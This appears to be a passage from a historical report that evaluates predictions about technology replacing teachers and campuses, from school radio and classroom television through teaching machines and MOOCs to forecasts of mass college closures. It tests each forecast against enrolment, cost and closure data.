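Wisconsin's school of the air began in 1931, when the state had more than 4,000 one-room and other small rural schools, most of whose teachers had never trained in music or art. It offered singing, drawing, science and nature study. Based on its registration forms, it reached an estimated 25 per cent of the state's elementary pupils in 1938–39 and more than half in 1953–54. Teachers registered a class for each series, so these estimates assume that each child followed about three. The share was still about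 36 per cent in 1970–71. Portland, Oregon, kept its school of the air going until the mid-1990s, with pupils writing and performing many of the programmes. In all these places a teacher stayed in the room, and the broadcasts supplemented the teacher's lessons with subjects that the school could not otherwise have taught well.

In *Teaching through radio* (1945), William Levenson, who directed the Cleveland schools' radio station, suggested that a portable receiver might one day be as common in the classroom as the blackboard. "Might one day" is too indefinite to be judged right or wrong, and the suggestion presupposes a classroom with a teacher. Later writers nonetheless often group it with Edison's predictions as a failed prediction.

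## Television, teaching machines and early computers, 1950s to 1980s

Many college radio stations had closed for lack of money, but school television began with support from the Ford Foundation, a rich American grantmaker. From the mid-1950s the foundation paid for televised lessons through its Fund for the Advancement of Education. According to the history article *From Sesame Street to Prime Time School Television* (2017), the fund put closed-circuit television, which travels by cable to chosen buildings, into schools in the Chelsea district of Manhattan. It also bought equipment for black schools across the South and supported televised lessons in a largely black district of Pittsburgh. Its officers hoped television could bring good teaching to children in poor, remote or segregated schools.

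According to the article, these projects had proved expensive failures by the mid-1960s. Pupils found the programmes dull, and teachers struggled to fit the fixed broadcast times into their timetables. Boston's school administrators estimated that only 4,000 of their 37,150 junior and senior high school pupils, or 11 per cent, had ever come across a television at school. The district owned less than one set per thousand pupils, and most did not work. In 1967 the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television concluded that the disappearance of classroom television would, with minor exceptions, "leave the educational system fundamentally unchanged".

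### Hagerstown

The best-known American system served Washington County, Maryland, whose main town is Hagerstown. It began in September 1956 with about $2 million from Ford, according to the timeline *50 Years of Instructional Television in Washington County, Maryland*. The Electronic Industries Association, a trade group for equipment makers, also sponsored it. The engineering paper *Washington County Educational Closed-Circuit Television Network, 1956–1957* (1957) describes six channels running at once to 23 schools.

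Some teachers feared that television would turn them into babysitters. Jean Moser, a history teacher in Hagerstown, decided that the fear was unfounded after sharing her classes with television teachers for nearly a year, according to the newsletter of the National Association of Educational Broadcasters (NAEB, 1957). Brish (1963), the county's superintendent, called television an addition to the school programme in *A Message From Superintendent Brish* and rejected the word "substitute". He wrote that school staff felt achievement had improved, but he gave no test scores, and he had run the project himself. He also wrote that savings from redeploying staff, equipment and buildings were paying for the system, so television probably did replace some teachers' hours.

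The savings became harder to find. Klees and Wells (1976), in *A Cost Analysis of Instructional Television in Hagerstown*, put the cost at $50 a year per student, or 44 cents for each hour a student watched. Those figures imply that the average student watched about 114 hours a year, or 38 minutes a day over a 180-day school year. Costs stayed high because production became more expensive, the number of students did not grow, and classes watched less.

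### American Samoa

American Samoa, a United States territory in the South Pacific, made television the core of its schooling. The account in Hack Education (2015), a blog on the history of educational technology, draws on a 1981 book by the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm and his colleagues. When H. Rex Lee became governor in 1961, most elementary schools had one room and no teacher held a mainland teaching certificate. The territory had recently spent $50 a year on each pupil, compared with $487 on the mainland.

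Lee asked the NAEB to study whether television could help. In January 1962 the association, whose members were broadcasters, recommended making television the main form of instruction. Nobody seriously considered training the existing teachers better or hiring American ones. For 1963 Congress approved about $4.75 million, roughly $1.6 million of it for television and the rest for new schools. Broadcasts began in October 1964, when only four of the 26 schools were finished. TIME's *Growing Up in Samoa* reported that the whole school system had been "turned over to television".

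The studios produced more than 6,100 lessons a year, and some studio teachers had to make 10 to 15 a week. In a September 1965 timetable for grades 7 and 8, pupils prepared for mathematics at 7:50, watched a broadcast from 8:00 to 8:20, and worked on the same material with their own teacher until 8:45. The other main subjects followed much the same pattern. Broadcasts took up just under two hours of a six-hour day, but the classroom teacher's instructions covered the rest as well, including what to say after a broadcast ended.

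President Lyndon Johnson visited a Samoan school and said that the children were learning twice as fast as before. He had no basis for the figure, because nobody had measured achievement before the television broadcasts began. Schramm's team later pieced together scattered test scores but could not show that television had succeeded or failed, "except that it did not accomplish the expected miracle".

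In the first systematic survey of opinion, in 1972, 70.6 per cent of fifth-graders said they learned better with television, but only 23.5 per cent of twelfth-graders agreed. Teachers complained that they could not slow down when a class had not understood, and worksheets often arrived long after the lesson. Language rules were a further handicap. Most studio teachers came from the mainland and taught in English, and they could use only words that the English course had already introduced at that grade.

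In 1973 the authorities let teachers decide whether to use a broadcast. High schools had stopped using the broadcasts by 1975, and by 1979 the studios were making only one series. The speed of the decline suggests that teachers had objected mainly to losing control of their lessons, though the poor programmes also gave them good reason to stop. Spending per pupil had reached $1,041 by 1980, and Schramm thought the excitement over television had helped persuade Congress to pay more.

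Even at the Samoan system's peak, when television had taken over much of the planning and presenting of lessons, pupils still attended school every day with a teacher in the room. The system therefore does not meet this report's definition of displacement.

### Equal scores

Schramm and Godwin Chu had by then reviewed the research on whether televised lessons taught as well as live ones. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media* (Jamison, Suppes and Wells, 1973) summarises their count of 421 comparisons from 207 studies. In 308 of them, or 73 per cent, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Students taught by television did significantly better in 63 comparisons, and students taught in the classroom did significantly better in 50.

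A result of this kind does not prove that two methods are equal, because a small study can miss a real difference. If television and live teaching had always been equally effective, and researchers had used the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 10 of the 421 comparisons would have favoured each side by chance. The actual numbers were five or six times as large, so some televised courses were probably better than the lessons they were compared with, and others worse.

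Stricter reviews found fewer differences between televised and conventional teaching. Stickell examined 250 comparisons in 1963. Only 10 fully met his standards for controls and statistics, and none of those showed a significant difference. Another 23 partly met them, and three of those favoured television. Jamison and colleagues suspected that strict controls helped to produce this result, because researchers who held everything constant except the medium ended up filming an ordinary lesson. Similar doubts about the "no significant difference" literature persisted for decades. Joy and Garcia, writing after attention had shifted to online courses, judged the research largely flawed and urged caution in interpreting it.

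Even if the scores really were equal, schools had no educational reason to switch, so television had to save money. It could do so only by reducing what schools spent on teachers, since a school that kept a teacher beside every set paid for both. Jamison and colleagues point out that the main way to substitute equipment for staff is to enlarge classes or cut the periods that pupils spend with a teacher.

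The comparisons also measured only the lessons, which are one part of what schools provide. Jamison and colleagues limited their survey to instruction inside schools, so the pupils watching television had the same building, supervision and classmates as everyone else. The survey also found that class size seldom made a consistent difference to test scores, except among young children, but schools did not conclude that they could manage with far fewer teachers.

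College students had more freedom to choose between television and live teaching. In a 1956 experiment, 312 chemistry students spent five weeks in a large lecture hall and five weeks in a small room with a television, and about a third then chose television for the rest of the course. Other surveys found that students generally preferred small discussion classes to television, and television to large lectures. Professors were fairly favourable to televised courses, but a substantial majority said they would rather send their own children to a university that did not use them for big introductory classes.

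### Teaching people at home

Television did better with people whom schools and campuses were not serving. *Sesame Street*, which began in 1969 with a budget of about $8 million, taught letters and numbers to children below school age. According to *From Sesame Street to Prime Time School Television*, the Educational Testing Service found that children watching at home gained at least as much as others learning the same things in school. Children who watched often may also have had other advantages, which weakened this first evaluation. In the second year, the researchers partly corrected for this by encouraging a randomly chosen half of the children to watch, and Jamison and colleagues report that disadvantaged children still benefited.

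In 1963 Harold Wilson, then leader of Britain's opposition, proposed a "University of the Air". He was prime minister when it received its charter as the Open University in 1969. It taught people mainly at home and required no school qualifications. Students received printed course books by post, sent in assignments for a tutor to mark, attended some local tutorials and usually spent a week at a summer school. BBC television and radio programmes accompanied the courses but took up only a small part of students' weekly study time.

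About 24,000 students began at the Open University in January 1971, and by 1980 it had roughly 70,000. Conventional British universities then had about 300,000 full-time students. Since Open University students mostly worked at around half the full-time pace, they did about a tenth of the combined study. Almost all the early students were over 21 and most had jobs, so few would otherwise have been on a campus, and the Open University added to campus study rather than replacing it.

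The Open University also lasted. It broadcast its final course programme in 2006, after moving to recordings and the internet, and still had well over 100,000 students in the early 2020s. Campus enrolment in Britain grew several-fold over the university's first half-century. Unlike the Iowa radio courses, which had offered a few credits and no route to a degree, the Open University offered complete degrees, supported by tutors and public funding.

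### Skinner's machine

The idea of a machine that would teach each pupil separately predates school television. In the 1920s the psychologist Sidney Pressey built a device that showed a multiple-choice question and moved on only when the student pressed the right key. He envisaged an "industrial revolution in education", but had given up in disappointment by 1932. The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner, known for training pigeons by rewarding each small step, revived the idea in the 1950s.

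Skinner's *Teaching Machines* (1958) describes a machine for older students. The student locks a disk of 30 short items, called frames, into a box. A window shows one frame with something missing, and the student writes the answer on a paper strip. Lifting a lever slides the answer under a clear cover, where the student can no longer change it, and uncovers the correct one. If the two match, the student pushes the lever sideways, which punches a hole in the paper and removes that frame from the next round. Returning the lever brings up a new frame. The student repeats the disk, seeing only the frames not yet answered correctly, until none remain.

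Most of the teaching came from the order of the frames. To learn to spell "manufacture", a child of eight or nine copied the word, then identified the part it shares with "factory" and the part it shares with "manual". In the next two frames the child filled in the missing *a*'s and *u*'s, and in the sixth wrote the whole word to complete a sentence. Skinner made each step so small that a pupil would rarely go wrong, because he thought immediate success fixed the behaviour. He compared the effect to that of a private tutor, who also waits until a pupil has understood.

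He estimated that four grades of spelling would take 20,000 to 25,000 frames at 15 minutes a day, or about 35 frames a day at 26 seconds each. Arithmetic would need the same number, so the two subjects together would take half an hour of the school day.

Skinner said that the teacher was out of date "as a mere reinforcing mechanism", meaning as a source of instant feedback on every answer (Watters, 2014, *The hidden history of ed-tech*). Writers often quote the remark without that qualification, but it did not forecast that machines would replace teachers. In an essay excerpted from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he made a more testable claim, that a machine could teach the same material as the teachers, books and films of the day in half the time and with half the effort. He called that estimate conservative.

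Lessons built from such frames, known as programmed instruction, did save time. Jamison and colleagues cite a 1962 review of 15 field experiments in which programmed instruction was always quicker than ordinary teaching, with higher scores in nine experiments and no difference in six. They concluded that it was generally as effective as a class and might take less time, a more modest finding than Skinner's figure of half the time. Results also depended heavily on who wrote the frames. In an economics experiment with more than 4,000 students at 48 colleges, adding one programmed textbook to the normal course raised scores, and adding another lowered them.

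According to Hack Education, Popular Science published a forecast in 1961 that half of all students would be using teaching machines by 1965. The forecast was wrong. In 1973, Jamison and colleagues described American teaching methods as "virtually 100 percent" traditional.

The industry's hopes had been much smaller than the forecast. TIME's *The Teaching Machines* reported that Grolier, an encyclopedia publisher, aimed to sell $5 million of machines and courses in the first year. Even at ten dollars a pupil, that would have equipped 500,000 children, or a few million if they shared, in a country with more than 40 million schoolchildren. Companies such as Polaroid and Eastman Kodak were already using programmed courses without machines. A book could hold the frames just as well, so schools had little reason to buy a machine.

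Skinner made a longer-term forecast in New Scientist in 1964, writing that teaching machines would probably be the conspicuous sign of a new technology of teaching in 1984. By then his machines, with their levers and disks, were gone, and American schools were buying small computers. Many of these ran drills that gave instant feedback, so he was partly right if they count as teaching machines.

### A tutor for millions

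The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who ran a research institute at Stanford University, made the best-known early forecast about computers in schools. In Scientific American in September 1966, he predicted that within a few years millions of schoolchildren would have what Alexander the Great had enjoyed, "the personal services of a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". Promoters of AI tutors have since revived the comparison.

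*Plug-in Instruction*, a Suppes essay from the same period, described computers as a way to help the teacher give individual attention at reasonable cost. Suppes did not say that the tutor would replace the school. He did have a commercial stake, since in 1967 he co-founded a company to sell computer lessons. If "a few more years" gets the same generous twenty years as "soon", his forecast should have come true by 1986. By then American schools had roughly a million computers and millions of children had used one, so he was right about access, but he was wrong about the tutor because no program of the time could hold a conversation as a tutor does.

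The lessons Suppes's group actually delivered were short arithmetic drills. In addition to their normal classes, pupils spent up to ten minutes a day at a teletype, a typewriter connected by telephone line to a computer at Stanford. Jamison and colleagues, including Suppes, report the rise in scores over the year in school grades, where 1.0 is the gain an average pupil makes in a year.

| Pupils | Gain with computer drill | Gain without |
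|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, grade 1 | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| Mississippi, grade 3 | 2.03 | 1.26 |
| Mississippi, grade 6 | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| California, first pair of schools, grade 4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| California, first pair of schools, grade 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The computer groups did significantly better in all six Mississippi grades. The two California groups did worse because teachers at the comparison school had added 25 minutes of arithmetic a day on their own initiative, which the investigators learned only at the end of the year. Extra practice with a teacher worked at least as well as the machine, though it took longer and required more effort from the teachers.

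A study of 312 deaf pupils is firmer evidence because the researchers assigned the number of sessions at random. Each ten sessions added about 0.084 of a grade. The group with the most sessions averaged 76 in five months, which implies a gain of roughly 0.64 of a grade. In a non-randomized study of fifth-grade boys, the relationship was much weaker, and doubling the number of sessions went with a score about 4 per cent higher. The survey's figure for this effect is a hundred times too large because its equation was misread. In New York, a project that telephoned children at home for five minutes of oral arithmetic produced no significant difference overall.

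These drills supplemented classroom teaching, so even the large gains in Mississippi did not show that a computer could replace a teacher. Computer-based college courses came closer to doing so. At the University of Illinois, nursing students learned maternity nursing on PLATO, a computer teaching system begun in 1960. All 38 students in one group finished within 50 hours, compared with 84 hours of lectures for the same material.

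PLATO was too expensive for schools. By the mid-1970s it served more than 150 locations, and the Control Data Corporation set out to sell it. According to Watters, the company charged $50 an hour for access, about $1,900 for each student terminal and $300,000 to develop a piece of courseware. If the hourly charge covered one student, it was more than a hundred times what an hour of Hagerstown television cost. PLATO failed as a teaching business, and the company's main success with it was an online test for securities salespeople.

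### Papert, Cuban and the school that stayed

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disliked computer drills. He had helped create Logo, a programming language for children, and wanted the child to control the computer. In 1984 he forecast that "there won't be schools in the future" because the computer would "blow up the school" (quoted in Cuban and Jandrić, 2015, *The dubious promise of educational technologies*). He was referring to the school as a system of classes, examinations, a curriculum and pupils grouped by age.

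This is an undated forecast of elimination, so it is neither a hit nor a miss. In December 2026 children in almost every country still attended schools with all four features. The forecast also does not specify whether children would stay at home or go to a building with no timetable. A 1981 children's book quoted by Hack Education was more explicit about home study but said only that there "could be no schools and no teachers".

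By 1993 Papert was writing that some teachers had used computers to change how children learned, and he blamed schools for stifling the change. The historian Larry Cuban, a former teacher and superintendent, had offered an explanation less hostile to schools in *Teachers and Machines* (1986). He described the same cycle for film, radio and television. Reformers made extravagant claims, researchers found that few teachers used the new device much, and the disappointed reformers blamed the teachers. Cuban argued that teachers had sound reasons. They had to keep order and cover a syllabus with thirty children in a fixed period, so they adopted tools that were simple, reliable and flexible enough to help. A textbook or blackboard met these needs more easily than a film projector or a broadcast at a set time.

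In the 2015 interview, Cuban added that advocates of virtual schooling promise faster learning but overlook the other things schools do, including preparing children to be citizens. He also thinks schools, like hospitals and armies, survive by absorbing each innovation into their existing routines.

Samoa fits Cuban's account closely, since use collapsed once teachers could refuse. So does the success in the 1970s of Prime Time School Television, an organisation that offered teachers guides for discussing commercial programmes in class. It printed 2,000 copies of its first guide and received requests for 262,000, according to *From Sesame Street to Prime Time School Television*. According to the same article, many teachers wanted screens of some kind, so the familiar story of administrators forcing machines on unwilling teachers is too simple.

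Cuban ended his book with his own forecast that computers would seldom take up more than 10 per cent of weekly teaching time in elementary schools, even under favourable conditions, and no more than 5 per cent in secondary schools. In the interview he said that this had been inaccurate, and that students and teachers used computers more than he had expected. He guessed that over 30 per cent of teachers used devices at least weekly and another 30 to 40 per cent at least monthly.

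Those figures do not disprove his forecast, because he had predicted a share of time and they are counts of teachers. Cuban had also observed classrooms himself. However, most American schools have probably passed both ceilings since pupils began to receive their own laptops. He underestimated how much schools would use computers, but he was right to expect that schools would remain.

Cuban repeated that expectation in 2014 in *Predictions about Technology in K-12 and Higher Education for 2025*, forecasting that online learning would spread very slowly in schools and that the age-graded school would survive. He did not foresee the pandemic closures that began in 2020 and sent most pupils online almost at once, but by 2025 the great majority were back in age-graded classrooms. In the 2015 interview he predicted that well over 90 per cent of American schools would still be physical, age-graded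 places in about 2040.

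## Online courses and the predicted end of the campus, 1997 to 2026

Most forecasters who wrote about film, television and classroom computers expected schools to stay open. In the 1990s the internet let colleges deliver whole courses, including readings, discussions and tests, to students who never met. Some forecasters then predicted the end of the campus, and several gave dates.

### Drucker's relics

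The management writer Peter Drucker had already called commuting to an office obsolete when he told Forbes in March 1997, "Thirty years from now the big university campuses will be relics." *Drucker Says "Universities Won't Survive"*, which Jones posted to an internet mailing list, quotes a fuller passage in which Drucker added that the college would not survive "as a residential institution". He argued that costs were rising as fast as those of health care with no visible improvement in the education, and that universities were already sending lectures off campus by satellite and two-way video at a fraction of the cost.

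Drucker predicted in March 1997 that big university campuses would disappear within 30 years. With three months left, they are still there, and the forecast will be wrong. Muehlenbeck and Pineda (2019) pointed out in *Are More Colleges Closing?* that no research university had closed in the 22 years after he spoke. They were writing for the American Council on Education, an association of colleges, but the claim is easy to check, and no major research university has closed since. Texas A&M University had about 41,000 students on its main campus in 1997 and roughly 70,000 in the mid-2020s.

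Duderstadt (1998), in *Transforming the University to Serve the Digital Age*, described a flurry of emails among the deans at the University of Michigan, where he had been president, after the interview appeared. He himself expected universities to separate admissions, counselling, teaching and certification, and to buy in whatever others did better, much as Nike sells shoes that other companies make. This partly came true. Many universities later hired companies to run their online degrees, but students still enrol at one university and receive its degree. Duderstadt also wrote that the classroom "may soon be replaced", which is too tentative to score as a forecast.

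### How a massive open online course works

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is a course that anyone with an internet connection can join, usually free, with no limit on enrollment. Students watch short recorded lectures, answer questions between lectures, and submit weekly assignments. Software marks anything with a checkable answer, such as a calculation or a computer program. Students often mark one another's essays against a checklist, and they answer each other's questions on a forum. Each additional student therefore takes almost none of the professor's time.

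Stanford University made the format famous in the autumn of 2011, when it opened three computing classes to the public. According to Wired's *The Stanford Education Experiment Could Change Higher Learning Forever* (2012), outside students received the same lectures and assignments as the campus class and had strict exam deadlines. They earned a "Statement of Accomplishment" but no course credit. About 160,000 people signed up for the artificial intelligence class taught by Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig, and about 23,000 of them (14 per cent) finished it.

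Three organisations grew out of the excitement. Thrun left Stanford to found Udacity, which made its own courses. His colleagues Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng founded Coursera, which carried courses made by universities. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded edX.

Thrun told Wired that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity might be one of them. The magazine also reported that he imagined job applicants touting their Udacity degrees within ten years (reposted in Allen, 2012). Past Speaks' *Fifty years from now, there will be only ten institutions* (2012) reconstructed the reasoning: if the best universities gave their courses away, nobody would pay to attend a local university of variable quality.

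That argument assumes that students pay only for courses. The Economist's *Learning new lessons* (2012) more carefully described a university as a bundle of seminars, lectures, exams and a social life, but still warned that online courses threatened doom for "the laggard and mediocre".

### Who finished

About 58 million people had signed up for a MOOC by January 2017, according to *How the Pioneers of the MOOC Got It Wrong* (Ubell, 2017). Higher Education Strategy Associates' *MOOCs at 10* put the worldwide completion rate at about 5 per cent. That is lower than the 17.8 per cent of correspondence enrolments at Scranton that got as far as the 1908 register, although correspondence students, unlike most MOOC students, had paid.

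The best data come from *The MOOC Pivot*, by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente (*Science*, January 2019), which analysed all the edX courses that Harvard and MIT taught from 2012 to 2018. The courses had 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. About half of those who registered never opened the course materials. In 2017–18 only about 3 per cent of registrations ended in a certificate, and the rate had not improved over six years. Of the people who registered in the first year, 38 per cent took another course the following year, compared with 7 per cent of those who registered in 2016–17.

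The 3 per cent figure understates how well the courses served those who meant to finish, because many people who registered were only browsing. Among students who paid for the chance to earn a certificate, 46 per cent completed the course in 2017–18. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also found that growth had come almost entirely from the world's richer countries, which weakens the claim that free courses would reach people with no university nearby.

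### San Jose State

San Jose State University in California tested whether a MOOC company could teach ordinary college students for credit. In spring 2013 it ran three courses with Udacity, in remedial mathematics, college algebra and statistics, at $150 each. Inside Higher Ed reported pass rates of at most 51 per cent in the Udacity courses and at least 74 per cent in the conventional versions.

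The comparison was unfair to Udacity, because its classes included high school pupils, and the remedial class took students who had already failed the subject. But these were the students cheap online courses were supposed to help. The university suspended the courses that July. Thrun told Metz, in *Sebastian Thrun on the Future of Learning*, that the students had worked hard and persisted but "didn't get the skills they needed". When the university ran courses again that summer, 83 per cent of students passed statistics and 73 per cent passed algebra, but more than half of the summer students already had a degree.

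In the same interview Thrun said that 85 per cent of students had completed Udacity's recent pilot courses, compared with 4 or 5 per cent for MOOCs in general. He attributed this to the reward of college credit and to staff who answered questions online and reminded students about homework. He was probably right, but his explanation undermined his forecast. Staff costs rise with enrolment, so a course that depends on staff in this way loses the main advantage of a MOOC. Results at San Jose State had also shown that students could complete a course without passing it.

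### What became of the companies

By 2016 Thrun had changed his mind. He told a technology conference that, given the choice, he would send his son to Carnegie Mellon University rather than Udacity (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Udacity Chief Says He Would Send His Son to a Traditional University*). He said a campus offered young adults a social life that Udacity could not, and he expected the two to coexist. By then Udacity was selling "nanodegrees", short courses in job skills. The consulting firm Accenture bought the company in 2024.

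Harvard and MIT sold edX in 2021 for $800 million to 2U, a company that ran online degrees for universities. 2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024 and emerged owned by its lenders. Coursera moved from single free courses to paid series and online master's degrees, went public in 2021, and agreed in December 2025 to merge with Udemy, a marketplace for courses. The universities that Coursera was supposed to replace became its suppliers, and Higher Education Strategy Associates describes the result as a platform on which they compete for students.

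Thrun's forecast of ten institutions runs to 2062, so it is too early to judge, though he had abandoned it within four years. The smaller forecast, that applicants would tout Udacity degrees by 2022, came true only if nanodegrees count as degrees. Employers such as the Indian retailer Flipkart did hire people because of their nanodegrees. However, that forecast was only about people using Udacity's credentials, so it can't be used to measure how many gave up a university place.

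The clearest success was the online master's degree in computer science that Georgia Tech began with Udacity in 2014, which cost students about $7,000. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, by Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais, compared applicants just above and just below the grade-average cut-off that the university used in the first round of admissions. Few of those just below it enrolled elsewhere, so the programme mostly added students who would not otherwise have studied for a degree.

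### Half of all colleges

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, drew a gloomier conclusion about colleges from his theory of disruptive innovation. In the theory, a newcomer sells a cheaper, lower-quality product to people whom established firms neglect, then improves it until it takes those firms' customers too. Christensen saw online learning as the cheap product and traditional colleges as the established firms.

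Writers disagree about when Clayton Christensen first predicted that half of all colleges would fail. Muehlenbeck and Pineda quote him as saying in 2011 that half of the 4,000 colleges in the United States would be bankrupt in 10 to 15 years. Econlib (2019) quotes a news report that traces the forecast to the 2011 book *The Innovative University*. Hill (2019), in *Christensen Scorecard*, found it in a recorded talk from 2013, in which Christensen said, "15 years from now, maybe half of the universities will be in bankruptcy". He gave fifteen years again in 2014, which moved the date to 2029 (EdSurge, *Clayton Christensen on disruptions both personal and business*, 2014). In 2017 he said it might take nine years rather than ten, which would be 2026.

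Christensen and his co-author Michael Horn made a more modest forecast in the New York Times in November 2013. They wrote that "the bottom 25% of every tier" would disappear or merge in the next 10 to 15 years, or by November 2028 at the latest.

The official figures come from NCES, the US government's education statistics centre, which lists the colleges that closed each year and counts those that were open. The figures cover degree-granting colleges that take part in federal student aid.

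| Type of college | Open in 2013–14 | Closed, 2013–14 to 2022–23 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,625 | 4 | 0.2 per cent |
| Private nonprofit | 1,675 | 141 | 8.4 per cent |
| For-profit | 1,424 | 581 | 40.8 per cent |
| All | 4,724 | 726 | 15.4 per cent |

Christensen's forecast for 2026 was wrong. Even if every for-profit college still open in 2022–23 had then closed, total closures would have reached only 1,409, or 30 per cent of the original number. ListEdTech, a market research firm that uses a broader list of institutions, found that 26.4 per cent had gone since 2013. This is the highest estimate available, about half of what Christensen forecast.

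Few of Christensen's listeners took "as many as half" to mean only a maximum. A defender could argue for that reading, under which no number of surviving colleges could prove the forecast wrong. In 2019 Mark Zupan, the president of Alfred University in New York State, publicly offered to bet $1 million that fewer than half of traditional universities would fail or merge by 2030. Christensen had not replied when the offer was reported, and he died in January 2020.

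### Horn's defence

The forecast about the bottom quarter is more accurate, and Horn has defended it several times. In *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* (2018), he argued that it was "directionally correct". He noted that 738 colleges with fewer than 1,000 students showed at least three signs of financial weakness, and that the total would pass a quarter if all of them failed. But weak colleges can last a long time. *Colleges Are Closing. Who Might Be Next?* (Kelchen, Ritter and Webber, 2025) cites a study of nearly 500 private colleges that had limited resources in 1972. Nearly 85 per cent of them were still operating in some form more than forty years later.

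Horn also widened the forecast in 2018. The 2013 version covered colleges that disappeared or merged, and he added those that went bankrupt and reorganised. In *How Harvard hurts small colleges* (Horn, 2019), he wrote that over a quarter would probably fail in the next 15 years, which moved the deadline to 2034. In *Will 25 percent of colleges consolidate?* (eCampus News), he described his revised period as 20 years from 2013. Edison had similarly restarted his ten-year forecast for the end of the textbook.

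His strongest evidence is the count of 726 closures, which critics had not expected. In *What to Make of the Wave of College Closures*, published by Minding the Campus, Andrew Gillen calculated that closures rose from about 15 a year in the decade before the forecast to over 70 a year after it. If that pace held for another six years, 24.6 per cent of colleges would have closed. But the average includes 2018–19, when 236 colleges closed, 206 of them for-profit. From 2020–21 to 2022–23 about 33 closed each year, and at that pace 19.6 per cent would have closed after six more years.

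Horn argues that mergers should also count, as the original forecast allowed. Georgia's public university system has gone from 35 institutions to 26, and Connecticut merged its 12 community colleges into one. Horn's rough tally of such changes came to at least 60 institutions. Adding those to the official closures gives 786, or 16.6 per cent.

The forecast covered every tier, but outcomes differed greatly between tiers. Four public colleges closed in ten years. Even if all 60 of Horn's mergers were of public colleges, under 4 per cent of public colleges would have closed or merged. Horn estimated that about 10 per cent of private nonprofit colleges had closed by roughly 2024, and calculated that another 28 a year would have to close or merge for nine years to reach a quarter.

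Colleges have recently closed more slowly than that, though the counts vary. Gap Letter's *Why Does Everyone Want To Start A College?* counted 16 small colleges that closed in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026. *9 Colleges Closing In 2026* (Farrington, 2026) listed nine nonprofit colleges that had closed or announced they would close in 2026, and ten mergers that were finished or under way. *Experts say higher education is an industry in turmoil* (Marcus, 2026) put the pace at about one closure every three weeks, or 17 a year. On these figures, about 12 per cent of the nonprofit colleges of 2013 had closed by late 2026. To reach a quarter by November 2028, more than 200 others would have to close or merge in two years. The deadline has not passed, but the forecast is nearly certain to fail.

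People disagree about closures partly because they count them differently. Kelchen (2024) noted in *How Many Colleges Really Close Each Year?* that the Wall Street Journal had reported more than 500 closures of private nonprofit four-year colleges in a decade. The official table lists 141 closures among all private nonprofit colleges over ten years. Counting branch campuses, mergers or colleges that never granted degrees can inflate a total, and the collapse of one for-profit chain can add dozens of closures at once.

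The critics made mistakes too. Muehlenbeck and Pineda concluded in 2019 that nonprofit colleges were closing at about the same rate as in the early 1990s, roughly 11 a year. Later official figures show 30 nonprofit closures in 2018–19 alone and an average of nearly 18 a year from 2016–17 to 2022–23. Hill, who was more cautious, estimated in 2019 that closures and mergers of public and nonprofit colleges would have to at least triple for a quarter of those colleges to close or merge within a decade. He did not rule that out, but they did not triple.

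### Did online courses close the colleges?

Under the scoring rule, a college that closes because there are too few teenagers to enroll does not count as displaced by the internet. Christensen and Horn never claimed that online learning was the only cause, so the question is how large a part it played. Horn wrote in 2018 that it was "only part of why" Christensen had made the prediction, and that the business model of traditional colleges was already broken.

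Online competition is a poor explanation for the for-profit closures, because for-profit companies were among the largest sellers of online degrees. Kelchen and colleagues found that the sector's revenue rose from $15 billion in 2002 to $46 billion in 2011 and fell to about $20 billion by 2018. They attribute the decline to falling enrolment, stricter regulation and the collapse of several large chains. Muehlenbeck and Pineda also blame the Obama administration's rules to control colleges that relied on federal student aid. Horn replied that he and Christensen had never expected for-profit colleges as such to be the disruptors. That is fair, but the closures are still not evidence that online learning had displaced anyone.

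The nonprofit colleges that closed were mostly small and depended on tuition. Kelchen and colleagues compared 1,671 colleges that closed between 1996 and 2023 with those that survived. Two years before closing, the typical failing college took 86 per cent of its revenue from tuition, compared with 45 per cent at colleges that stayed open. The researchers trained a program on these records to predict closures at private colleges, and 84 of the 100 colleges it rated most at risk closed within three years. The analysis identifies weak colleges, but the researchers say it is not causal, so it does not show what weakened them.

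Undergraduate enrolment has fallen since it peaked in 2010 at just over 18 million, according to Minding the Campus, and Gillen expects 16.7 million next year. The share of high school graduates who go straight to college fell from 70 to 62 per cent in a decade, and enrolment of people aged 25 and over has nearly halved since 2008. These totals include online students, so most of the missing adults stopped enrolling altogether rather than moving to an online college. Gillen therefore doubts Christensen's mechanism. He sees some successful online colleges, such as Southern New Hampshire University, but no wave of new institutions pushing out the old ones.

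*The Competitive Effects of Online Education*, by David Deming, Michael Lovenheim and Richard Patterson, provides the most direct evidence that online colleges took students from campuses. Online colleges expanded quickly after 2006, when Congress exempted online courses from the 50 percent rule. Places with little existing competition, such as a town with one college, were more exposed to the new competition than a city with twenty. After 2006, enrolment fell in these places relative to the others, and the losses fell mainly on less selective private colleges, the kind that have since closed. Online competition probably hastened some closures, but no study has estimated how many, and the timing of the rest fits the loss of students and rising costs better than it fits online competition.

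In April 2026, OPB's *More than a quarter of private colleges are at risk of closing* reported an estimate by the consulting firm Huron that 442 of 1,700 private nonprofit colleges were at risk of closing or merging within ten years. That is 26 per cent, almost the same share as in the 2013 forecast. The estimate cannot be scored as right or wrong, even in 2036, because a college can be at risk and survive.

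### The closures that the pandemic was going to cause

When Covid-19 emptied campuses in March 2020, several commentators expected many never to reopen. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, sorted more than 400 American universities that summer into those that would thrive, survive, struggle or perish. He expected the strongest to partner with technology companies and teach far more students online. Galloway had founded a company that sold online business courses.

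Predictions of mass college closures during the pandemic were wrong. The Hechinger Report found that 35 colleges shut down in 2021, compared with 120 in 2016. The NCES table also shows fewer closures in each of the three academic years after 2019–20 than in any year from 2013–14 through 2019–20. Galloway's four categories cannot be scored because they include neither a share of colleges nor a date.

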